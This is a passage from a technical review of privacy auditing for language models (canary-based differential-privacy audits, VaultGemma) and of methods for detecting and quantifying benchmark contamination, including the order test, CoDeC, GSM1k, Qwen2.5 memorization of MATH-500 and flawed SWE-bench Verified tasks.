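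*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that developers underestimate leakage because they use canaries made of random tokens, which models do not memorize especially well. The strongest canary that Panda, Tang and colleagues propose in the paper ends in a token that they add to the vocabulary and use nowhere else. A model that has never trained on this token gives it a very low probability, so even a little training on it is easy to detect. When they fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model without differential privacy, an attack at a 1% false-positive rate detected 49.6% of these canaries, compared with 4.2% of those that ended in a random token.

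They then fine-tuned GPT-2 with a guaranteed ε of 4. The new-token canaries gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.97 over four set-ups, compared with 0.09 for random tokens. They describe this as the first black-box audit of a language model to give a meaningful bound from one run.

The audit's success depended on favourable conditions. The model trained on each canary about 100 times, and the training loss covered only the canary's last token. The bound fell to zero when the model trained on each canary only about once, and also when the loss covered every token. Pretraining usually makes few passes and computes the loss on every token, so the same audit would probably find little there, whether or not the training was private.

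| Audit | Model | What the auditor saw | Guaranteed ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues | image classifier | every update | 4 | 1.8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | image classifier | every update | 8 | 6.7 |
| Boglioni and colleagues | image classifier | finished model | 8 | 0.7 |
| Boglioni and colleagues | image classifier, pretrained on public images | finished model | 8 | 1.2 |
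| Panda and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned | token probabilities of the finished model | 4 | about 1 |

The white-box result of 6.7 shows that the guarantee of 8 is not very loose against someone who sees every update. The black-box results may be so low because hiding the updates gives real protection, or because the attacks are weak. Xiang and colleagues cite work by Tudor Cebere and others in which hiding the updates did not improve the guarantee, although those auditors used specially constructed canaries. A developer would be unwise to promise an ε of 1 just because an audit found no more than that.

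All these audits require the auditor to plant canaries before training. Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, propose instead using random strings already in the training data, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format to serve as non-members, which allows a fair comparison between members and non-members without retraining. The auditor still needs to know which strings were in the data.

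### Average examples and the worst case

Auditing a training method with ordinary examples can lead to the opposite conclusion from auditing it with canaries. Dagréou and colleagues attacked image classifiers at a false-positive rate of 5%. They detected 5% of randomly chosen training images, which is no better than chance, but 22% of images with deliberately wrong labels and 31% of their optimized canaries. A training method may therefore fail to protect people with unusual data even if it protects the average person in the dataset.

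In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined five defences that had no formal guarantee. They found that earlier tests had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten, partly because those tests had not looked at the most vulnerable examples. A well-tuned version of DP-SGD did better than all five, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

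Removing the most vulnerable examples from the training data can leave others exposed. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and others removed the images that were easiest to detect as training data and retrained the model. Other images that had been safe then became easy to detect. An example is unusual only relative to the rest of the data, so removing the outliers turns other examples into outliers.

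The worst case also depends on the attack. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails. Their canaries were emails that a language model wrote at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Membership inference worked best on the strangest emails, but moderately strange ones were the easiest to reconstruct in a test that gave the model 50 tokens and checked the next ten. Canaries made of random tokens were harder to detect than the strangest emails unless the model had trained on them 30 times.

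Mitchell and colleagues prefer canaries that resemble real emails, partly because the results can reassure users that data like theirs is safe. This aim is reasonable, but it differs from testing a worst-case guarantee, for which an implausible canary is valid. The researchers note that a good audit result is necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private, and they also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD.

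In a second experiment, only text generated by the fine-tuned model was released, and another model was fine-tuned on it. The second model still leaked some of the original canaries, though less than the first. Differential privacy would also cover this kind of leak, because its guarantee extends to anything produced from the model.

### VaultGemma

Developers often apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Google instead trained a 1-billion-parameter model entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start. Google trained the model on the 13-trillion-token collection used for Gemma 2. Batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, because a large batch strengthens the shared signal relative to the noise that DP-SGD adds.

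The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences that 13 trillion tokens would fill, so it fails the rule of thumb given earlier. The problem is mostly theoretical, because the same DP-SGD noise also gives a guarantee with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

A more important limitation is that the guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document fills several sequences, and repeated sequences count separately. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, though it sampled most sources fewer than three times. In general, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε for k copies, so for seven copies ε would be 14. The guarantee would then allow the phone number in the earlier example to appear with a probability of about 12%, instead of less than one in a million. This is an upper limit, not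 an estimate of what the model does, but it means that the guarantee offers little assurance about information repeated across many pages.

Google also ran the standard 50-token test of discoverable extraction on about a million training samples. It found no exact matches and no approximate matches (those differing from the original by up to 10%). Every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount. The result is good evidence that extraction of this kind is very rare, but the test does not verify ε. A model trained with too little noise because of a bug might well pass it.

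The privacy came at a considerable cost in performance, as these benchmark scores (in per cent) show:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe. The gap was widest on TriviaQA, which fits the theory that a model has to memorize rare facts to be accurate about them.

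*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss in the models' text. It measured the share of factual statements that were correct. On scientific topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, the averages were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%.

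## When can benchmark contamination be detected?

Benchmark scores such as VaultGemma's measure how well a model answers new questions only if those questions were not in its training data. Otherwise, the model may have memorized some of the answers. Contamination should be easier to detect than the presence of a single text, because an auditor can pool weak evidence from hundreds of questions. But tests that pool evidence this way have worked much less well on benchmarks than on the far larger collections researchers usually use to validate them.

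How an auditor can test for contamination depends on what they can access. A developer can search the training data. Anyone with an open-weight model can calculate token probabilities. Customers of a commercial service often see only the text the model generates.

### Searching the training data

The standard method is to search for runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. A developer might flag every question that shares 13 consecutive words with a training document. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) note in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that such searches can produce many false positives. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so those passages will match the data of any model trained on Wikipedia, even if the model never trained on SQuAD's questions or answers.

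The search can also miss contamination, because a reworded question may share no long run of words with the original. Outsiders have to trust the developer's account of the search, and some developers have released models without publishing one.

### The order test

Oren and colleagues look for contamination using the order of a benchmark's questions, a clue that does not depend on how hard the questions are. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. A model trained on that file may learn the order and give it a higher probability than other orders, whereas a model that never trained on the file should do so only by chance.

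This reasoning requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the creators arranged them, as with a random shuffle. The condition fails if the questions are numbered or duplicates are next to each other, because a capable model may then assign a higher probability to the original order without having trained on it.

The simplest version of the test is a matched comparison between the benchmark's published order (the candidate) and random shuffles of it (the controls), scored by the probability the model gives each order. As before, the number of controls limits how low the p-value can go, so reaching one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

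Oren and colleagues therefore split the benchmark, typically into 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, they calculate the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average for about 50 shuffles of the same block. If the model did not train on the file, these differences should average zero, and a t-test checks whether their average is above zero. This version can give very small p-values with little computation, although its false-positive guarantee is only approximate for small samples.

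To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten shuffled test sets in the data. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a second experiment, it detected some sets that appeared twice and was fairly reliable for sets that appeared about four times.

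They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, which is borderline given how many tests they ran. MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, shows why exchangeability matters. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for a model trained only on biomedical papers, though neither model could have trained on them. After dropping those files, they got p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 7B and 0.011 for Mistral 7B. They treat these as suggestive because selecting files removed the test's guarantee.

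Benchmark creators could solve this problem by shuffling their questions before publication and announcing it. The published order would then work like a randomly chosen canary. The test would still miss contamination from web pages that quote single questions, or from a benchmark file that a developer reshuffled before training.

### Context that helps or hurts

A model usually predicts a text better after another example from the same dataset, which reveals the format, vocabulary and style. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, found that the extra example often makes predictions worse if the model has trained on the dataset. They suggest that it adds little that the model has not already learned and disrupts recall of the memorized text. Their method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), has three steps:

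1. Calculate the average log-probability per token of a text x from the dataset.
2. Put another randomly chosen text from the dataset in front of x, and calculate the log-probability of x again. The change is Δ(x).
3. Repeat this for all N texts, and report the share that became less probable:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\Delta(x_i)<0\big]$$

If the added example lowers the probability of 170 out of 200 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues regard any score above 80% as a warning sign. Most datasets that a model has not trained on score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60%, because an example unrelated to the question acts as noise. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

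In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999. The zlib attack, the best of the older methods tested, reached 0.896. In OLMo 7B, all datasets scored about 50% before training, as expected from random fluctuations, and the scores of training and unseen datasets had separated after about 2% of the training run.

A high CoDeC score doesn't show that a model trained on the particular questions in the benchmark. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also very high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. This is a serious limitation because many benchmarks come with separate training questions that developers may legitimately use. CoDeC cannot easily distinguish a model trained only on those from one also trained on the test questions.

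### Using only the model's output

CoDeC needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Researchers at NASK, a Polish research institute, adapted the idea to models that return only text. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, give the model the true beginning of a document and check whether the next token it produces is correct. They then repeat the query with excerpts from three similar documents in front. The excerpts can correct a wrong prediction, spoil a correct one or make no difference. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse:

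$$S=\frac{\text{spoiled}}{\text{spoiled}+\text{corrected}}$$

In one patent from the training data of a small Pythia model, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

Only about one prediction in ten changes, so testing every position would waste most of the queries. The researchers choose up to 16 positions per document where the preceding tokens also occur in the excerpts, because the excerpts are most likely to influence the next token there. An audit of 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 queries.

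The new method separated training datasets from unseen ones with a mean AUC of 0.952 across 11 models with known training data. CoDeC scored 0.961 on the same task, and a test of word-for-word extraction scored 0.732. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of unseen datasets, the new method flagged 9 of 179 unseen datasets and 116 of 129 training datasets. For single documents, its AUC fell to 0.780.

Lau and colleagues warn that their unseen datasets were mostly newer than the training data, the same flaw that made earlier membership tests look better than they were. A classifier that used only the text, without any model output, reached an AUC of 0.718. To find out whether their score merely reflected such differences, they fine-tuned a Pythia model on GSM8K (school mathematics), on MBPP (short programming tasks), on both or on neither:

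| Fine-tuned on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The texts were the same in every row, so the differences between rows must come from training. In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 datasets. The method's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.951 for CoDeC. The zlib attack's AUC was 0.550, down from 0.759 in the main test, which suggests it had partly been detecting differences between old and new text there.

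These experiments are good evidence that the score responds to training, but they don't confirm the 0.952. Fine-tuning on a few datasets leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining. In the random experiment, counting correct predictions without any excerpts gave a better AUC than the new method, 0.935. The method beat that count only in the main test, which relied on date-based controls.

The method did not work on commercial models. Without excerpts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded as assistants instead of continuing the document about 93% of the time. Opus received the maximum score of 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems because of three changed predictions in a single document. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but material that was probably in their training data, such as Wikipedia, received scores close to those of posts and problems from 2026.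 Lau and colleagues suggest that stronger models already predict most tokens correctly, which leaves few predictions for the excerpts to change. They do not interpret the Claude scores as evidence of contamination and describe the whole commercial audit as exploratory.

### How much contamination a test can find

A leak may affect only part of a benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculated how large that part must be for an audit to find it. Suppose a model trained on a share α of a benchmark's m questions. Suppose also that such questions score e standard deviations higher, on average, than questions the model did not train on. This e is the detector's signal strength. The leak raises the benchmark's average score by αe standard deviations, while random variation in the average is about 1/√m. Detectability depends on the ratio of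 the two:

$$\alpha\, e\,\sqrt{m}$$

For an 80% chance of detection at a false-positive rate of 5%, the ratio must be about 2.49. The smallest share that the audit is likely to find is therefore

$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.49}{e\sqrt m}$$

With 500 questions and a signal strength of 0.5, this gives 2.49/(0.5 × 22.4), or about 22%. The audit would probably miss a leak of 50 questions and would be likely to find one only if it affected more than about 110. The same formula gives these values for other cases:

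| Signal strength | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

Finding a leak half as large takes four times as many questions. Repeating the same questions is not a substitute for adding new ones, because the answers are not independent. With a signal strength of 0.1, an audit of 500 questions would have less than an 80% chance of detecting even a completely contaminated benchmark.

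The table assumes that the auditor knows exactly how well the model scores on uncontaminated questions. In practice, the auditor has to estimate this score from a control group. With 250 control questions, the 500 benchmark questions provide only as much information as 167 would if the score were known exactly, and the detectable share rises from 22% to about 39%.

A better detector can increase e, but only up to a limit set by how differently the model behaves on questions it has trained on. Shihab and colleagues proved that when the product of α, this limit and √m is close to zero, no test of the same outputs can flag a contaminated benchmark much more often than a clean one.

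The formula failed when the sample sizes it gave were small. The researchers randomly split collections of text in half and continued training small models on one half, so the two halves differed only in whether the model had trained on them. In the nine cases that passed their checks, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts for detecting contamination of 20%. The actual chance of detection was between 1% and 74%, below the intended 80%. The formula's bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate for such small samples, but the researchers did not isolate the cause. They got better results by simulating the test on data reserved for planning. The simulations usually gave larger sample sizes, but produced no recommendation in the case with a 1% chance of detection.

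The failure does not directly contradict the calculation for 500 questions. In three other experiments, the formula recommended between 208 and 371 questions, and the test reached 80% power with 256 or 512, the next sizes the researchers tried. But the formula was again too optimistic, so 22% is best treated as a rough minimum.

### Results on 25 models

A contamination test can give an incorrect result, even with enough questions, if it compares the wrong things. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) applied three methods to 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 outcomes (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures. Each method failed for a different reason.

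The dataset inference method of Maini and colleagues compares a suspect set of texts with a similar set that the model has not trained on. It gave correct results in 28 of 32 cases on parts of the Pile, where random splitting had made the two sets alike. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to ordinary benchmarks, using the published training questions as the suspect set and the test questions as the reference. The method wrongly identified both MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, as training data for three OLMo 2 models, probably because the two sets of questions differed in difficulty or style.

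Post-hoc dataset inference avoids the need for real unseen texts by training a small model to write imitations. When that model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, a classifier could usually distinguish its imitations from real text without consulting the audited model. With these imitations, the method got 12 of 32 outcomes right on the Pile, worse than guessing. With imitations from a generator trained on nearly all the available text, it got 23 right.

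CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile it was tested on, whether or not the model had trained on that part, so it was right in exactly half the cases. It did give training data higher scores than unrelated benchmarks, as its developers had found. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it to compare models, not to certify a particular benchmark.

Dataset inference also often missed contamination. It failed to detect training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in all seven medical models tested. This weakens another of the study's conclusions, that Google's Gemma 3 models had probably not trained on GSM8K's training questions. The study based that conclusion on the models' low CoDeC scores and on dataset inference not flagging them.

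### Rewording and later training

Shihab and colleagues measured how much rewording weakens the signal. They continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on SQuAD questions and answers, with four copies of each item, and compared its loss on these items with its loss on others. They subtracted the same difference in a model that had not trained on the items, and averaged the results over five training runs:

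| Form in the training data | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.70 |
| Words in shuffled order | 0.44 |
| Answers only | about 0 |

By their formula, the smallest detectable leak in a 500-question benchmark would rise from 11% with the exact wording to 16% with paraphrases. This comparison is approximate because the paraphrased set had 138 items and the others had 200. Training on the answers alone left no detectable signal, although a model might still benefit from memorizing them.

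Rewording the questions defeats a search for identical wording, and the order test was not designed to handle it. CoDeC is harder to evade. Its score on MMLU stayed high even when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on cropped or otherwise altered versions of the questions. This is because CoDeC detects familiarity with a whole type of text, which also prevents it from identifying which questions leaked.

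Later training can also hide contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined models that were fine-tuned on benchmark questions and then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method often used to improve step-by-step reasoning. The GRPO training weakened the signals that detectors rely on, even though it lasted at most 156 steps. The paper predicts that the much longer training of leading reasoning models would reduce existing detectors to nearly random guessing. It rejects the explanation that the models had forgotten the questions, so a model might keep its unfair advantage after these signals have weakened.

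Not all later training has this effect. Lau and colleagues' method detected pretraining data in Pythia models about as well after instruction tuning and preference training as before. For OLMo 7B, the AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.859. These models had not gone through long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so the two findings are compatible.

### What a negative result shows

A negative result is informative only if the same test would probably have found contamination of a given size. Oren and colleagues could judge this because they had planted test sets in a model's training data themselves. They concluded that the public models were unlikely to have trained on most of the benchmark files more than two to ten times, but they could not rule out a single copy. This conclusion depends on the public models memorizing about as much as the model trained on the planted test sets. Larger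 models tend to memorize more, but the Hubble experiments found that the same number of copies leaves a weaker trace after training on more data.

Shihab and colleagues recommend reporting every negative result with the detector's signal strength, the number of questions and the checks on the control group. Readers could then see whether the audit had ruled out a leak of 10% or only one of 60%. But outsiders testing a closed model usually have no questions known to have been in the training data, so they cannot measure the signal strength. In that case, the table of detectable shares can show only what the audit would have found under different assumptions.

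They also developed a method that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the contaminated share. In their audits of 512 texts, this minimum was always zero, even when a large share was contaminated. Certifying contamination of 10% to 20% would have required between 3,500 and 79,000 texts in each comparison group, far more than most benchmarks contain. A minimum of zero from such an audit is therefore no evidence that the benchmark is clean.

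## How much does contamination inflate scores?

Even proof that a model trained on a benchmark does not show how much its score rose as a result. A claim that contamination inflated a score has three parts, and each needs its own test:

- The model trained on the questions. Researchers check this by searching the training data or by using the statistical detectors described in the previous section.
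- The model memorized them. Researchers check whether it can complete a question or recall its answer from a prompt that does not give them away, and whether it fails on similar questions that it cannot have trained on.
- The score is higher than it would otherwise have been. Showing this takes a model trained without the questions, or new questions that are equally hard.

A model can memorize answers to questions that it could have solved anyway. Suppose it can solve a share a of a benchmark unaided and has memorized the answers to a share m. If memorization is unrelated to difficulty, it raises the score by

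$$m\,(1-a)$$

Memorizing 30% of the answers adds only 6 percentage points to the score of a model that can already solve 80% of the questions, but 24 points to the score of one that can solve 20%.

### Planting test questions

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the inflation directly. They trained models from scratch on web text and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions, with their correct answers. Different groups of questions appeared different numbers of times, and 10,000 questions never appeared. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

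| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest. The researchers estimated from the 774-million-parameter model's results that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, even though 10,000 questions would make up only 0.003% of its training text.

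The models had memorized particular questions and learned almost nothing that helped with others. One heavily contaminated model answered more than 97% of its inserted questions correctly. It scored 42.2% on questions it had not trained on, compared with 41.9% for an uncontaminated model. The researchers had first removed near-duplicates, which they found in all seven benchmarks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, 2026) found that contamination also raises scores when models write out their answers. They added copies of the MATH test set to the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters.

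In one experiment, further training on new text removed the effect of contamination. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions during one stretch of a 124-million-parameter model's training, then continued training without them. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still scored higher on all the inserted questions than on questions it had not seen. After five times as much further training, they found no difference in accuracy, even for questions inserted 144 times. A later repeat of the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* had less clear results. After the same amount of further training, the effect was still statistically significant for questions with 144 copies and for those with the fewest, but not for those in between. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, which would make small remaining effects hard to interpret.

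Larger models also forget benchmark data as training continues. Bordt and colleagues inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained OLMo 7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone, although scores on two of the benchmarks were still about 2 points too high.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step t₁ that directly remains at step t₂ is

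$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, only 1% of an early update would remain after about 150,000 steps. In the experiments, the models forgot the questions faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. The estimate is rough because early updates also influence later ones.

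Despite these results, contamination can still inflate scores in large models. Forgetting depended on new text. When the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the effect of contamination levelled off above zero. Questions spread evenly over the training run raised scores more than questions concentrated near its end, and a popular benchmark may well be spread this way across many web pages. The experiments also covered only pretraining, but developers often add questions and answers in the last phases of training, when little training remains in which the model could forget them.

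### Reworded questions in Soofi S

Bordt and colleagues inserted exact copies of test questions, but reworded questions can also inflate scores. They cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points after training on rephrased test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that such gains go beyond memorizing the test but fall short of the general improvement a benchmark is supposed to measure.

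Such questions ended up in the training data of Soofi S, a German-English model that Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. It has 31.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. One of its training datasets was supposed to contain only rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the dataset also contained rephrased test questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including the widely used GPQA Diamond subset. The test questions appeared in English and machine-translated German.

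GPQA has no separate practice questions, and the website that hosts it files the test questions under the default name "train". The developers' software selected data by that name, so it included the test questions by mistake. Outsiders found the error in July 2026, after the consortium had disclosed its training data. The consortium then dropped GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the averages of all 16 models in its comparison, and their ranking did not change.

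It is unknown how much the leak raised the GPQA score. The score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, but scores on other tests rose in much the same way. It did not jump suddenly, but that is only weak evidence that the leak had no effect, because leaked questions spread through the data would raise the score gradually. However, the model still got more than half the questions wrong, so it cannot have memorized most of the answers in a form it can use.

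The leak also makes an earlier comparison unreliable. The Decoder's original article credited the German-heavy training data with a 9.6-point advantage on GPQA Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The leaked questions may explain some of that advantage, but the two models' training data differed in too many other ways to tell how much. The consortium could find out by repeating the last part of training without the leaked questions.

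### Writing a fresh copy of a benchmark

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models, and kept the problems private.

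The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models trained only on text from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either, so its result is weak evidence.

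The table shows how many percentage points higher some of the models scored on GSM8k than on GSM1k. The standard prompt included worked examples from GSM8k's practice questions, and the second prompt used other examples and a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8k score, standard prompt | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
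| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 89.7% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

These gaps have a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the small ones could be due to chance. Scores also depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math's GSM8k score rose to 76.0% with the second prompt, probably because the scoring program had rejected the format of many correct answers with the first. The model's negative gap in the table is therefore not good evidence that it was free of contamination.

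With the standard prompt, the strongest models of the time scored almost the same on GSM8k and the new problems. GPT-4o's gap was 0.2 points. This does not rule out that GPT-4o had trained on GSM8k, because it solved 92.9% of the new problems, so even memorizing every GSM8k answer could have added only about 7 points.

A gap can have causes other than memorization. If memorization were the main cause, the models with the largest gaps should assign the highest probability to GSM8k's text. Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate rank correlation between the two, 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that it learned something about the solutions from the separate model that graded its reasoning in training. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8k problems and gave the text a high probability, but had almost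 no gap. Developers can also create a gap by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

### Qwen2.5 and random rewards

Besides inflating scores, contamination can distort conclusions about training methods. In 2025, several studies reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards. The same training did little for Llama models. Qwen seemed able to improve at mathematics without being told which answers were right.

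Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. This is close to a matched comparison. Llama's results suggest that the missing text was hard to guess, and Qwen's failure on the newer problems suggests that the prompts did not reveal it. Together, these results are strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500.

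Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the gains from random rewards by generating arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have trained on. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards. They conclude that contamination was the main reason random rewards had seemed to work.

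This second conclusion is less certain. Besides being absent from the training data, long calculations with decimal answers are a different kind of task from competition problems. The researchers also changed the reward, from marking answers right or wrong to scoring how numerically close they were. A set of new problems written to match MATH-500, as GSM1k was written to match GSM8K, would have been a better control.

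Part of the apparent gain also came from the studies' misleadingly low baseline. The standard chat format lowered the Qwen base model's initial score, and much of the improvement during reinforcement learning only returned the model to the score it could already get without that format.

Wu and colleagues also suggest how random rewards could help a model retrieve memorized answers. GRPO, the training method they used, limits how far an update can move a token's probability, in their example to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so only the lower limit can take effect. On average, this raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, even if the rewards are random. It would make memorized answers more likely, but also any other answers the model was already confident about, so this mechanism is not by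 itself evidence of contamination.

### Why OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. The model's fix passes if it satisfies tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers removed faulty tasks from an older collection, and it became a standard measure of progress in AI programming.

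In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it had not requested. The remaining flawed tasks had other faults.

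One task is to make a program read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", whose name isn't in the task description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails, but a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the name.

When a flawed test makes fair attempts almost always fail, *a* in the earlier formula is close to zero, and each memorized fix adds nearly its full value to the score. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

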